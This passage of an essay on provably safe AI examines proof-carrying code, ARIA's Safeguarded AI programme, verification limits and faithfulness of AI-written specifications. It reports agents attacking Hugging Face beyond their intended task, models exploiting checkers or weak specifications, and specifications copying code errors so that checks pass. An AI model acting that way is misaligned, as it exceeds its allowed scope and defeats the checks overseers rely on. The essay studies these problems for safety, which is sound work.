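In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that engineers should design systems with a proof in mind, so that nobody has to verify arbitrary software. They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any code without a valid one.

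An untrustworthy AI could write both the code and the proof, because a proof checker would reject a false proof. The checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the formal language Metamath that is about 300 lines of Python. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They value neural networks for their ability to learn, and think ordinary code could do the same work once training has discovered a good algorithm. Either the AI would write down what it knows as code, or researchers would use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm from the network. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI able to write down everything it knows might already be as capable as the systems they want to control.

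In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. So far, nobody has converted a large language model into ordinary code that does the same work. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software, and supports formal verification as one method among several. But he argues that if verified code does part of a job and a neural network does the rest, developers still have to deal with the network's risks. He also doesn't think they can avoid those risks by building only tools that answer questions, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer.

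Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling advanced AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof, and conclude that a safety property without a proof must have a violation that an attacker could find. This is right in principle for a computer with finite memory. Either some sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state, or a complete list of the reachable states proves that none does. But 300 bits of memory already have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a flaw exists, and an attacker also has a huge search to do.

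### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that verifies what it does.

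By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to write safety specifications for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Its members said a lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from using such agents.

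ARIA changed direction in November 2025, when it dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later decided against a second round of industrial applications, though the first projects could run to their planned end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives much less protection if people can use an equally powerful model without it.

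Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools for AI-assisted verification and will first apply them to cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Each team will receive roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million, and a separate team will attack what they build. The first round of applications closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA says in a later version of *Safeguarded AI* that it will announce the winners in the coming months.

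ARIA's programme has stopped pursuing its most ambitious goal, so it is unlikely to show whether a gatekeeper can certify what powerful AI does in the physical world. ARIA's stated reasons for stopping do not include finding that a proof was impossible.

### Ordinary software around the model

Proof has gone furthest with conventional software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how programs can use a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of code, and took about 20 person-years, including building tools.

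Much of such a proof concerns invariants, which are statements that are true when the system starts and that every operation preserves, so they stay true however long the system runs. One invariant might be that no two programs have permission to write to the same piece of memory. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

Ammann reports that verified software components, including seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. Even if the ratio stayed at seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of code, a million-line program would need 23 million lines of proof.

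AI could make this affordable. In September 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates many proof steps, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. These figures are over a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems. But the benchmark consists mostly of short programs, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could verify an operating system.

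A low success rate does less harm here than it would with unit tests, because the checker rejects an incomplete proof and the model can try again. Dalrymple also argues that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, since a model has to prove its code correct for every case. This is true of the code, but a model can still look for faults in the checker or satisfy a specification that is too weak.

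Verified software would help contain AI agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and some of them continued after noting that the attack was outside their intended task. A verified barrier could make some break-ins impossible, if its assumptions about the hardware and the attacker hold. But it can't ensure that an agent uses its legitimate access well. For example, an agent allowed to send email can use the same verified program to send a truthful report or a threat.

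### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also prove properties of the network itself, although these are usually narrow. A robustness certificate proves that no small change to an input, such as slightly altering a picture's pixels, will change the network's answer. One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take.

Take a tiny network with one input x and two internal units:

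h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

The network answers "yes" if h₁ − h₂ is positive. Suppose x is 0.5 and we want to show that the answer stays the same for every input between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the network answers "yes" for every input in the range.

For inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, h₁ can be as low as 0.6 and h₂ as high as 0.9. This only shows that h₁ − h₂ is at least −0.3, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, because h₁ and h₂ rise together and their difference is always 0.5, but the calculation treats the two ranges as independent. Splitting the inputs into 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 solves the problem, since each half gives a lower limit of 0.1, but it doubles the length of the proof. If a network has 100 inputs and we have to split the range of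 each one in half, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

A developer can also modify a network to make it easier to certify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random noise to a picture many times and take the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. That answer can't change as long as the total size of the alteration to the picture is less than

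σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values.

This proof works for any network, however large, because it uses only the network's answers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against alterations smaller than 0.5. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because a program estimates p by sampling. It also covers only small changes to the pixels, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise a dog in an unusual pose.

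In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues went beyond robustness and proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They trained the transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists, and the work grows exponentially with the length of the list. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long.

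A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. For example, if the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output, researchers can calculate how badly each step could go wrong without running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser limits, so a network that was almost always right might have a much lower proven accuracy. The limits were tighter when the explanation behind the proof matched the network more closely.

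Much of the looseness came from small errors with no obvious pattern. An explanation of a network is usually approximate, and the errors it leaves may mostly cancel out when the network runs. A proof can't assume this without a reason, so it has to allow for the worst combination. These allowances add up through the network, which Gross and colleagues identify as a central obstacle to short proofs. A model with billions of parameters has far more places for the allowances to build up.

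### A large model in the world

Hatfield-Dodds argues that formal methods can't handle the weights of even a small language model with a few billion parameters. He also warns against simplifying the problem by treating a computer's numbers as exact. Computers round after each operation, so in standard floating-point arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A proof that assumes exact numbers may therefore not apply to the program that runs.

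Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid much of this difficulty, because their verifier can check the model's outputs instead of its weights. The shuttle bus does this when its braking program overrides the network. But checking outputs requires a world model that predicts their effects. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since developers must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

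Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in 2024. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to the complete set of symbolic rules that a proof requires. Even with perfect rules, a prediction depends on the initial state of the world, which we usually have poor data about. For example, nobody can measure every cell in a patient's body before predicting what a drug will do.

Omohundro replied that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity do give us a complete theory of the physics of everyday life. Engineers also use tested models of materials, fluids and circuits, and some researchers are now translating such models into Lean. Critics answered that nobody can derive most large-scale behaviour from particle physics. Engineers use different approximations for different problems, choose them using measurements, and add large safety margins for whatever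 the approximations leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that perfect physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that we have to learn from observation.

The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA to order, which could help someone produce a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest guarantee, that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. A program could prove that an order doesn't match any sequence on a list, but this proof would not show that an unlisted sequence is harmless.

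Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the appropriate amount.
2. If an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

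The second reply is the weakest. An attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI system could also have an accurate model that no person can understand or check. The third reply is right, and writing assumptions down lets regulators and critics challenge them. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a long proof may make people more confident in its conclusion than its weakest assumption justifies.

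Software that affects other software raises the same difficulty. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's objections noted that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that proving its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown fault in a database on the internet is much harder. The proof would need to describe every system the program might reach, including faults nobody has found.

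In that discussion, Omohundro wanted to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the hardware AI runs on, from specified kinds of attack. This aim is narrower than proving that an advanced AI always acts safely, and it looks much more achievable. He also passed on a forecast that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, and the year's results in mathematics have largely borne it out. Better provers make verified infrastructure easier to build, but they don't provide the missing knowledge of biology or human behaviour. An AI system might also cause harm without breaking into any of the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a very serious problem.

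### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that guarantees of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. To see why, suppose a program must never open a certain safe. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs it and then opens the safe. This program breaks the rule exactly when the computation stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given computation stops, which Turing proved impossible.

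Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what happens if a gatekeeper has unlimited time and doesn't need to reach a verdict on every program. It has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every entry needs a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks can't both be complete for any of three rules:

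- A program must never perform a forbidden operation. Every violation has a certificate, the number of steps after which the operation occurs. But no rulebook can provide certificates for all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.
- A program's public output must not depend on a secret. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later. If one output falls silent while the other continues, the silent program may have stopped or may just be slow. Neither rulebook can be complete.
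- A program must eventually answer every request. One answer doesn't guarantee the next, and a long wait doesn't prove that an answer will never come. Again, neither rulebook can be complete.

Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem. Consider a program that contains the whole rulebook for permitted programs, searches for a certificate that it is itself permitted, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook had such a certificate, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. An error-free rulebook therefore can't contain one, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is permitted, but the rulebook can't certify it. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook, and Pérez-Acle proves that every error-free rulebook of n bits leaves out some permitted program of about n bits.

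A time limit makes every rule decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Großmann describes similar obstacles for neural networks. Verifying even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one type of transformer, verifying some simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder.

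These theorems concern methods that must work for every program or every network of some type, so they don't show that any particular system lacks a proof. Großmann says they don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and Pérez-Acle says his results don't make gatekeeping hopeless. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from specially constructed programs and was not typical.

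A developer who designs a system for verification can often avoid the difficulty. Suppose a program will never open a certain safe, but nobody can prove it. The developer can put the program inside a second one that blocks any attempt to open the safe. The combined program is easy to prove safe, and it behaves exactly as the original would have, because the original never makes an attempt. The same approach works for secrets. If a program's public output doesn't depend on a secret, the developer can give the program a dummy value instead, and the public output stays the same. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right that undecidability in general doesn't prevent proof in a chosen case.

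Finding a provable replacement is harder when the rule requires the program to do something useful. A developer can guarantee an answer to every request by returning a standard reply after ten seconds, but the original program might have given a better answer after eleven. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit the programs in between, so a developer whose safe program is omitted can rewrite it in a form that is on the list.

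The undecidability results don't apply to every neural network. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program could in principle check them all. In practice, even ten-token inputs are far too numerous. An agent with no limit on its running time or memory is more like a general computer program, and the undecidability results do apply to such agents as a class. Trained networks are also not designed to make proofs easy, unless developers include verification in the training. Developers are more likely to succeed by proving something about the software that limits what the network can do.

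A program can block an operation it can recognise, such as a command to open a safe or write to a protected file. Harm cannot be recognised from the command alone, because the same order for a chemical might supply a school laboratory or a poisoner. To block harmful orders, a program needs a definition of harm and a way to predict what the buyer will do.

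## What is lost when the specification must be written before the answer?

Somebody has to write that definition of harm before the first order arrives. Every checker can likewise only apply a specification that somebody has already written. The people who write the specification may leave something out, or a translator may turn what they meant into a formal statement that means something else. The writers may also not know what they want until they have seen some outputs. And if the specification is too hard to write, they may work on a different problem.

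### What nobody wrote down

The clinic manager's repaired specification for sorting names requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the names in the input, which rules out returning an empty list. A function that shuffles the names at random until they happen to be in order meets both conditions, because it never returns a wrong list. But twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so at a billion shuffles a second the receptionist would wait 77 years on average.

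The manager adds a time limit. But each name in her file has a telephone number beside it, and the specification covers only the names. A function can pass every check by sorting the names and leaving the numbers in place, which gives most patients somebody else's number. She rewrites the specification to cover whole records, and the next function sorts the records correctly but also deletes the appointments file. She wanted all of this from the start, but had no reason to state each requirement until she thought of a function that violated it.

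In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar argument about more dangerous software. Smith points out that every program relies on a model of the world that leaves almost everything out. A proof of correctness can't show that this model matches the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. The system could have met its specification exactly if the specification didn't account for the moon.

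*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifications to contracts. Economists have long recognised that contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every situation, describe it precisely or prove to a court that it occurred. Contracts still work because people rely on more than the written terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows what her employer would want. Courts and social norms fill many of the remaining gaps. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The paper therefore argues that AI researchers should find ways for machines to use the norms that complete human contracts. A checker can't use these norms, because it enforces only the written terms and can't find out what the parties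 meant.

Omissions also affect software with a machine-checked proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that run across several computers. By reviewing code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients incorrect results. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Faria (2017) quotes the paper's finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the layer of code that connects the verified part to everything else. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca's team found no bugs in the distributed protocols themselves, which the proofs covered.

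Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that nobody verifies the specification, which may guarantee too little or too much. One of their examples is whether a system carries out each request at most once. Computers often resend a message when they get no reply. If the specification doesn't forbid acting on the same message twice, a verified payment system could charge a customer twice.

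Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in verified systems with the known bugs in unverified ones. In the same mailing-list thread, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other techniques. The study can't show whether proof was the best use of the effort, but it is good evidence that proof works where people apply it and that the remaining bugs are mostly in what they assumed or left out.

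### When the formal statement means something else

An early version of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how someone can show that a precise definition matches the vague intuition it is supposed to capture. A formal proof can't show this, because the intuition isn't formal. Rosser reminded mathematicians that their intuition "is the final authority".

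AI systems now do much of this translation, and *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. The study asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Lean can check whether a statement compiles, which means it is well-formed, but not whether it has the same meaning as the textbook's statement. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore graded the faithfulness of each statement that compiled, and the study accepted a statement if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample from another system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

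| System | Statements that compiled | Statements accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The agent could send drafts to Lean and revise them in response to error messages. This feedback made the agent far more productive, but many of the extra statements were wrong. When Lean feedback was the only tool, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. An agent can often remove an error message by changing what the statement means, and Lean does not detect the change. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that were rejected when the agent had the full set of tools, and confirmed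 that 54 were wrong.

One of these errors is easy to miss. The textbook says that if a nonempty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. This is true because a matrix multiplied by its inverse is the identity. The agent's Lean version looks the same, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition, since zero times zero is zero and the "inverse" of zero is zero, but it doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

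The newest models seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 of their statements that compiled. A more careful review, by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, classified only four of the 54 as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. This review had caught about five in six of the errors people had found in older systems' work. But nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may have been trained on the textbooks, which are public.

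The judge's mistakes matter more as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Consider a check that accepts 10% of a translator's wrong statements and rejects 10% of its correct ones. If the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, 79% of the rejected statements are wrong. If it gets only 1% wrong, that share falls to 8%, so a person who reviews the rejected statements will mostly find nothing wrong with them. The reviewer also won't see the one in ten wrong statements that the check accepted.

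Some statements have no single right formal translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes a "not decidable" verdict for when the source leaves a substantive choice of meaning open. Zhang and colleagues marked 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context. A translator can translate such a statement literally or guess what its author intended.

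Translating a program's requirements into a formal specification adds another risk, because the translator may base the specification on the program being tested instead of on the requirements. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a problem description and a C program that might or might not solve it. The models wrote a formal specification, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met it. If the specification is faithful and the program is wrong, the proof should fail.

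The study included 903 incorrect programs that people had written for programming contests. Each of the three models produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. Most of the other specifications were malformed, wrong in some other way or too complicated to classify. The worst outcome, a specification that let the incorrect program pass, occurred for 33 programs with GPT-5.5 and 83 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak to expose it.

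One contest problem asks for the number of squares in a diamond pattern that starts with one square and grows by a layer at each step. The answer for the nth pattern is 2n(n − 1) + 1. Suppose a programmer wrote 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, and the model copied it into the specification. The verifier would confirm that the program meets the specification for every n, even though the program returns 5 for the first pattern, which has only one square.

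Wang and colleagues also tested correct programs, and more specifications passed verification when the models saw only the code (22.7%) than when they also saw the problem description (18.5%). For the diamond problem, GPT-5.5 used the description to define the pattern layer by layer, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the code's formula. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula, and the specification passed immediately. A developer who judged specification writers by how often their specifications pass would therefore favour those that copy the code.

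The one-quarter figure probably understates what AI can do now, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and stronger models have appeared since. They also classified the specifications by running up to 40 test cases on each, a method that agreed only moderately with human analysis. The danger of copying a program's mistakes remains whatever the exact figure, but a developer can reduce it by writing the specification before showing the model any code.

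### Learning what you want from the answers

Writing the specification first works only if people already know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals write automatic checks for the output of a language model that had to pick out the named people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The participants marked some outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

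Many participants changed their criteria as they worked. Two started by requiring every item on the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Another wasn't sure whether a hashtag such as #Nike should count as a mention of the company, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

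Participants also meant different things by the same written criterion. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags. One didn't want Nike on the list if the tweet mentioned it only as #Nike, while another wanted to keep Nike and remove the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for a # in the output and was right for only one of them.

Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards criteria drift. They conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. But a study of nine people working on an unfamiliar task can't establish this in general, and a specialist may have much firmer criteria for work they do every day. People may also change their criteria without learning what they really want. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model.

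Later research found similar instability among scientists. In Zhang, Wang and Chen's *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing they would see it again. The average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual scores moved so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points would be convincing evidence that a person had changed their mind. An AI system tuned to the first round of ratings then chose new ideas, but its apparent improvement disappeared after a correction for the change in each person's ratings.

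The experiment measured changes over time, not what people learned from the outputs, and much of the change may be random. But random change is also a problem for a specification, because a checker built from one round of ratings will turn that day's accidental judgements into permanent standards.

More direct evidence comes from *iRULER* (2026), a study of people writing rubrics for AI to use in evaluating text. Participants found that applying their rubrics to examples helped them see whether the criteria matched their intentions. In alignment research, Wen and colleagues likewise learned of some shortcuts their rules had to exclude only when their agents took them.

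### Choosing a refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to explain why he disagrees with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Wentworth thinks Christiano expects AI to do much of the work of alignment because Christiano believes solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth believes they are generally hard to verify. He says that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find it was worse than it could have been in ways he hadn't noticed. For example, a badly positioned screen makes his neck sore, but he doesn't notice the angle while he is working. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see. He expects alignment research from AI to be bad in similarly hidden ways, because people don't know what to look for.

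A commenter asked whether Wentworth believed that P and NP are different, since many problems would then be easier to check than to solve. Wentworth replied that most real problems aren't in NP at all. Suppose he wants to know which refrigerator is best according to his long-term values. He has no idea how to write a program that tests whether a given refrigerator is the best one. A proof from an AI system wouldn't help, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

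Another commenter argued that choosing Wentworth's refrigerator is hard because nobody can describe a procedure for doing it, and that more computing power wouldn't help. Some mathematical problems, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, are extremely slow to solve, but anyone can describe a procedure that would eventually give the answer. If someone could write a function that scored refrigerators, and a computer could calculate it quickly, the problem would be easy, because the computer could score every refrigerator in the shop and choose the highest.

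Christiano didn't reply, but several commenters said that Wentworth had misrepresented him. They said he thinks verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. One pointed out that Christiano considers it hard to judge whether a job applicant will be good at the work. Another didn't care whether a refrigerator had hidden flaws unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. People can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, and they benefit greatly from delegating such work.

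Wentworth answered that his argument requires only one property of an AI system to be both necessary for human survival and hard to verify. His candidates include the absence of strategic deception and a concept of a human being that extends to new situations the way ours does. He still thinks people might successfully hand over most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect it to go well.

The comparison with generation explains why delegation usually saves work, but it doesn't show whether the result is good enough. This hardly matters for household goods, because a buyer who overlooks a flaw and gets a noisy refrigerator can buy a different brand next time. Wentworth's argument is strongest when a hidden flaw could be catastrophic and nobody would find it in time. His household examples don't show how common such flaws would be in alignment research.

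Wentworth also suggests that when an important property is hard to verify, achieving it becomes the main bottleneck, because people can delegate the rest. Suppose a safety project has eight months of work that a machine can check and two months that it can't. If AI does the checkable part 100 times faster, the whole project takes about 2.1 months, with 96% of that time spent on the uncheckable part. This is a great improvement if people then give that part their full attention. But researchers who need results may do more checkable work instead, because it now produces results much faster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an old finding in economics that strong rewards for measurable work can lead people to neglect work that nobody measures.

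This kind of selection also affects the studies of specifications. Wang and colleagues started with about 10,000 contest problems and kept 1,083, after removing those with incomplete descriptions, those with outputs that didn't fit a standard format, and others their tools couldn't handle. This was a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it removed some of the problems that were hardest to specify. The two Anthropic studies of automated research also started with problems that already had a usable score. None of this shows how much research people neglect because they can't specify it, which is hard to measure because the research was never done.

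### Partial, revised and tested specifications

A partial specification can still be useful, because breaking a single rule is enough to reveal a bug. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to write formal specifications for existing software and then searches for ways the software can violate them. One of its targets was libgomp, a library that helps programs run several tasks at once. Specula found two bugs that occur only when the tasks' steps happen in a particular order, which ordinary tests rarely produce. It didn't need a complete specification of libgomp to find them.

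AI can draft such rules quickly, and people can review what it finds. The work on libgomp took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review. Across 14 systems, Specula reported 136 bugs and reproduced the violation in the real code for all of them, though two had no severe consequences. This works well because a rule that is too strict produces a reported bug, and someone can check whether the bug is real. Because a missing rule produces no report, partial specifications are very good for finding faults or ruling out a particular kind of harm, but they can't establish that a system is safe in every way that matters.

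Tests can reveal some of the missing rules. Dafny's verifier doesn't run the following test:

```
var result := Sort([3, 1, 2]);
assert result == [1, 2, 3];
```

It tries to prove the second line using only the specification of `Sort`. If the specification requires only that the result be in order, the proof fails, because an empty list is also in order. With the manager's second condition, the result has to be [1, 2, 3]. One small example is enough to expose the omission.

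In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests of this kind exposed every defect in the AI-written specifications for 110 Dafny programs, though a few defects required extra tests that were supposed to fail. According to the paper, the method depends on an adequate set of tests, which is its main limitation. For example, the test above doesn't include telephone numbers, so it can't reveal that the specification ignores them. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by testing a translated statement against auxiliary theorems. Both methods work when people already know the right answer in some cases, even if they can't state the general rule.

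People can also revise a specification after seeing what goes wrong. *BesFS* (2018), which presents a file system with a machine-checked proof, first required the current position in a file to be less than the file's size. This rule overlooked new files, which have a size of 0 and whose only valid position is also 0. The failed proof led the developers directly to the omission, because the rule conflicted with something else they wanted to prove.

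Revision is less reliable when nobody knows whether the specification or the output is wrong. Wang and colleagues let models revise their specifications for up to three rounds, using feedback from the verifier. For incorrect programs, the number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5 peaked after one round and then fell. Later revisions may have changed the specifications to fit the programs' mistakes.

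Revising a specification also requires that its mistakes show up early enough and do little enough damage to be fixed. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, an engineer with 45 years of experience listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of their problems took decades to appear. Chen and colleagues were able to add a benchmark after finding that their jailbreak methods made models refuse harmless requests. Nobody could rely on the same approach for a fault that first appears when an AI system is too powerful to correct.

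The published version of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper (1979) argued against expecting much from program verification, partly because real programs change constantly and often have very complicated specifications. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it and using it in other work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that anyone would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed with the paper's conclusions in *Letter to the Editor*, published later that year. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but presented a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic form of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

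AI has weakened part of the 1979 argument. If a machine can write a new proof in a few hours, developers can revise the specification much more often, and nobody has to read the proof. Developers still have to understand the specification, so its complexity remains a serious problem.

Writing the specification first is much easier when it is short, as it often is for a theorem in Lean. A specification for ordinary software may save little or no work. Wentworth says that stating what he wants from a piece of C code in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

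Even a short statement can depend on definitions the reader doesn't see, as the theorem about matrices did. Three people reviewed 59 translations in *Beyond Compilation*, and pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time, although each translation was of a single textbook statement.

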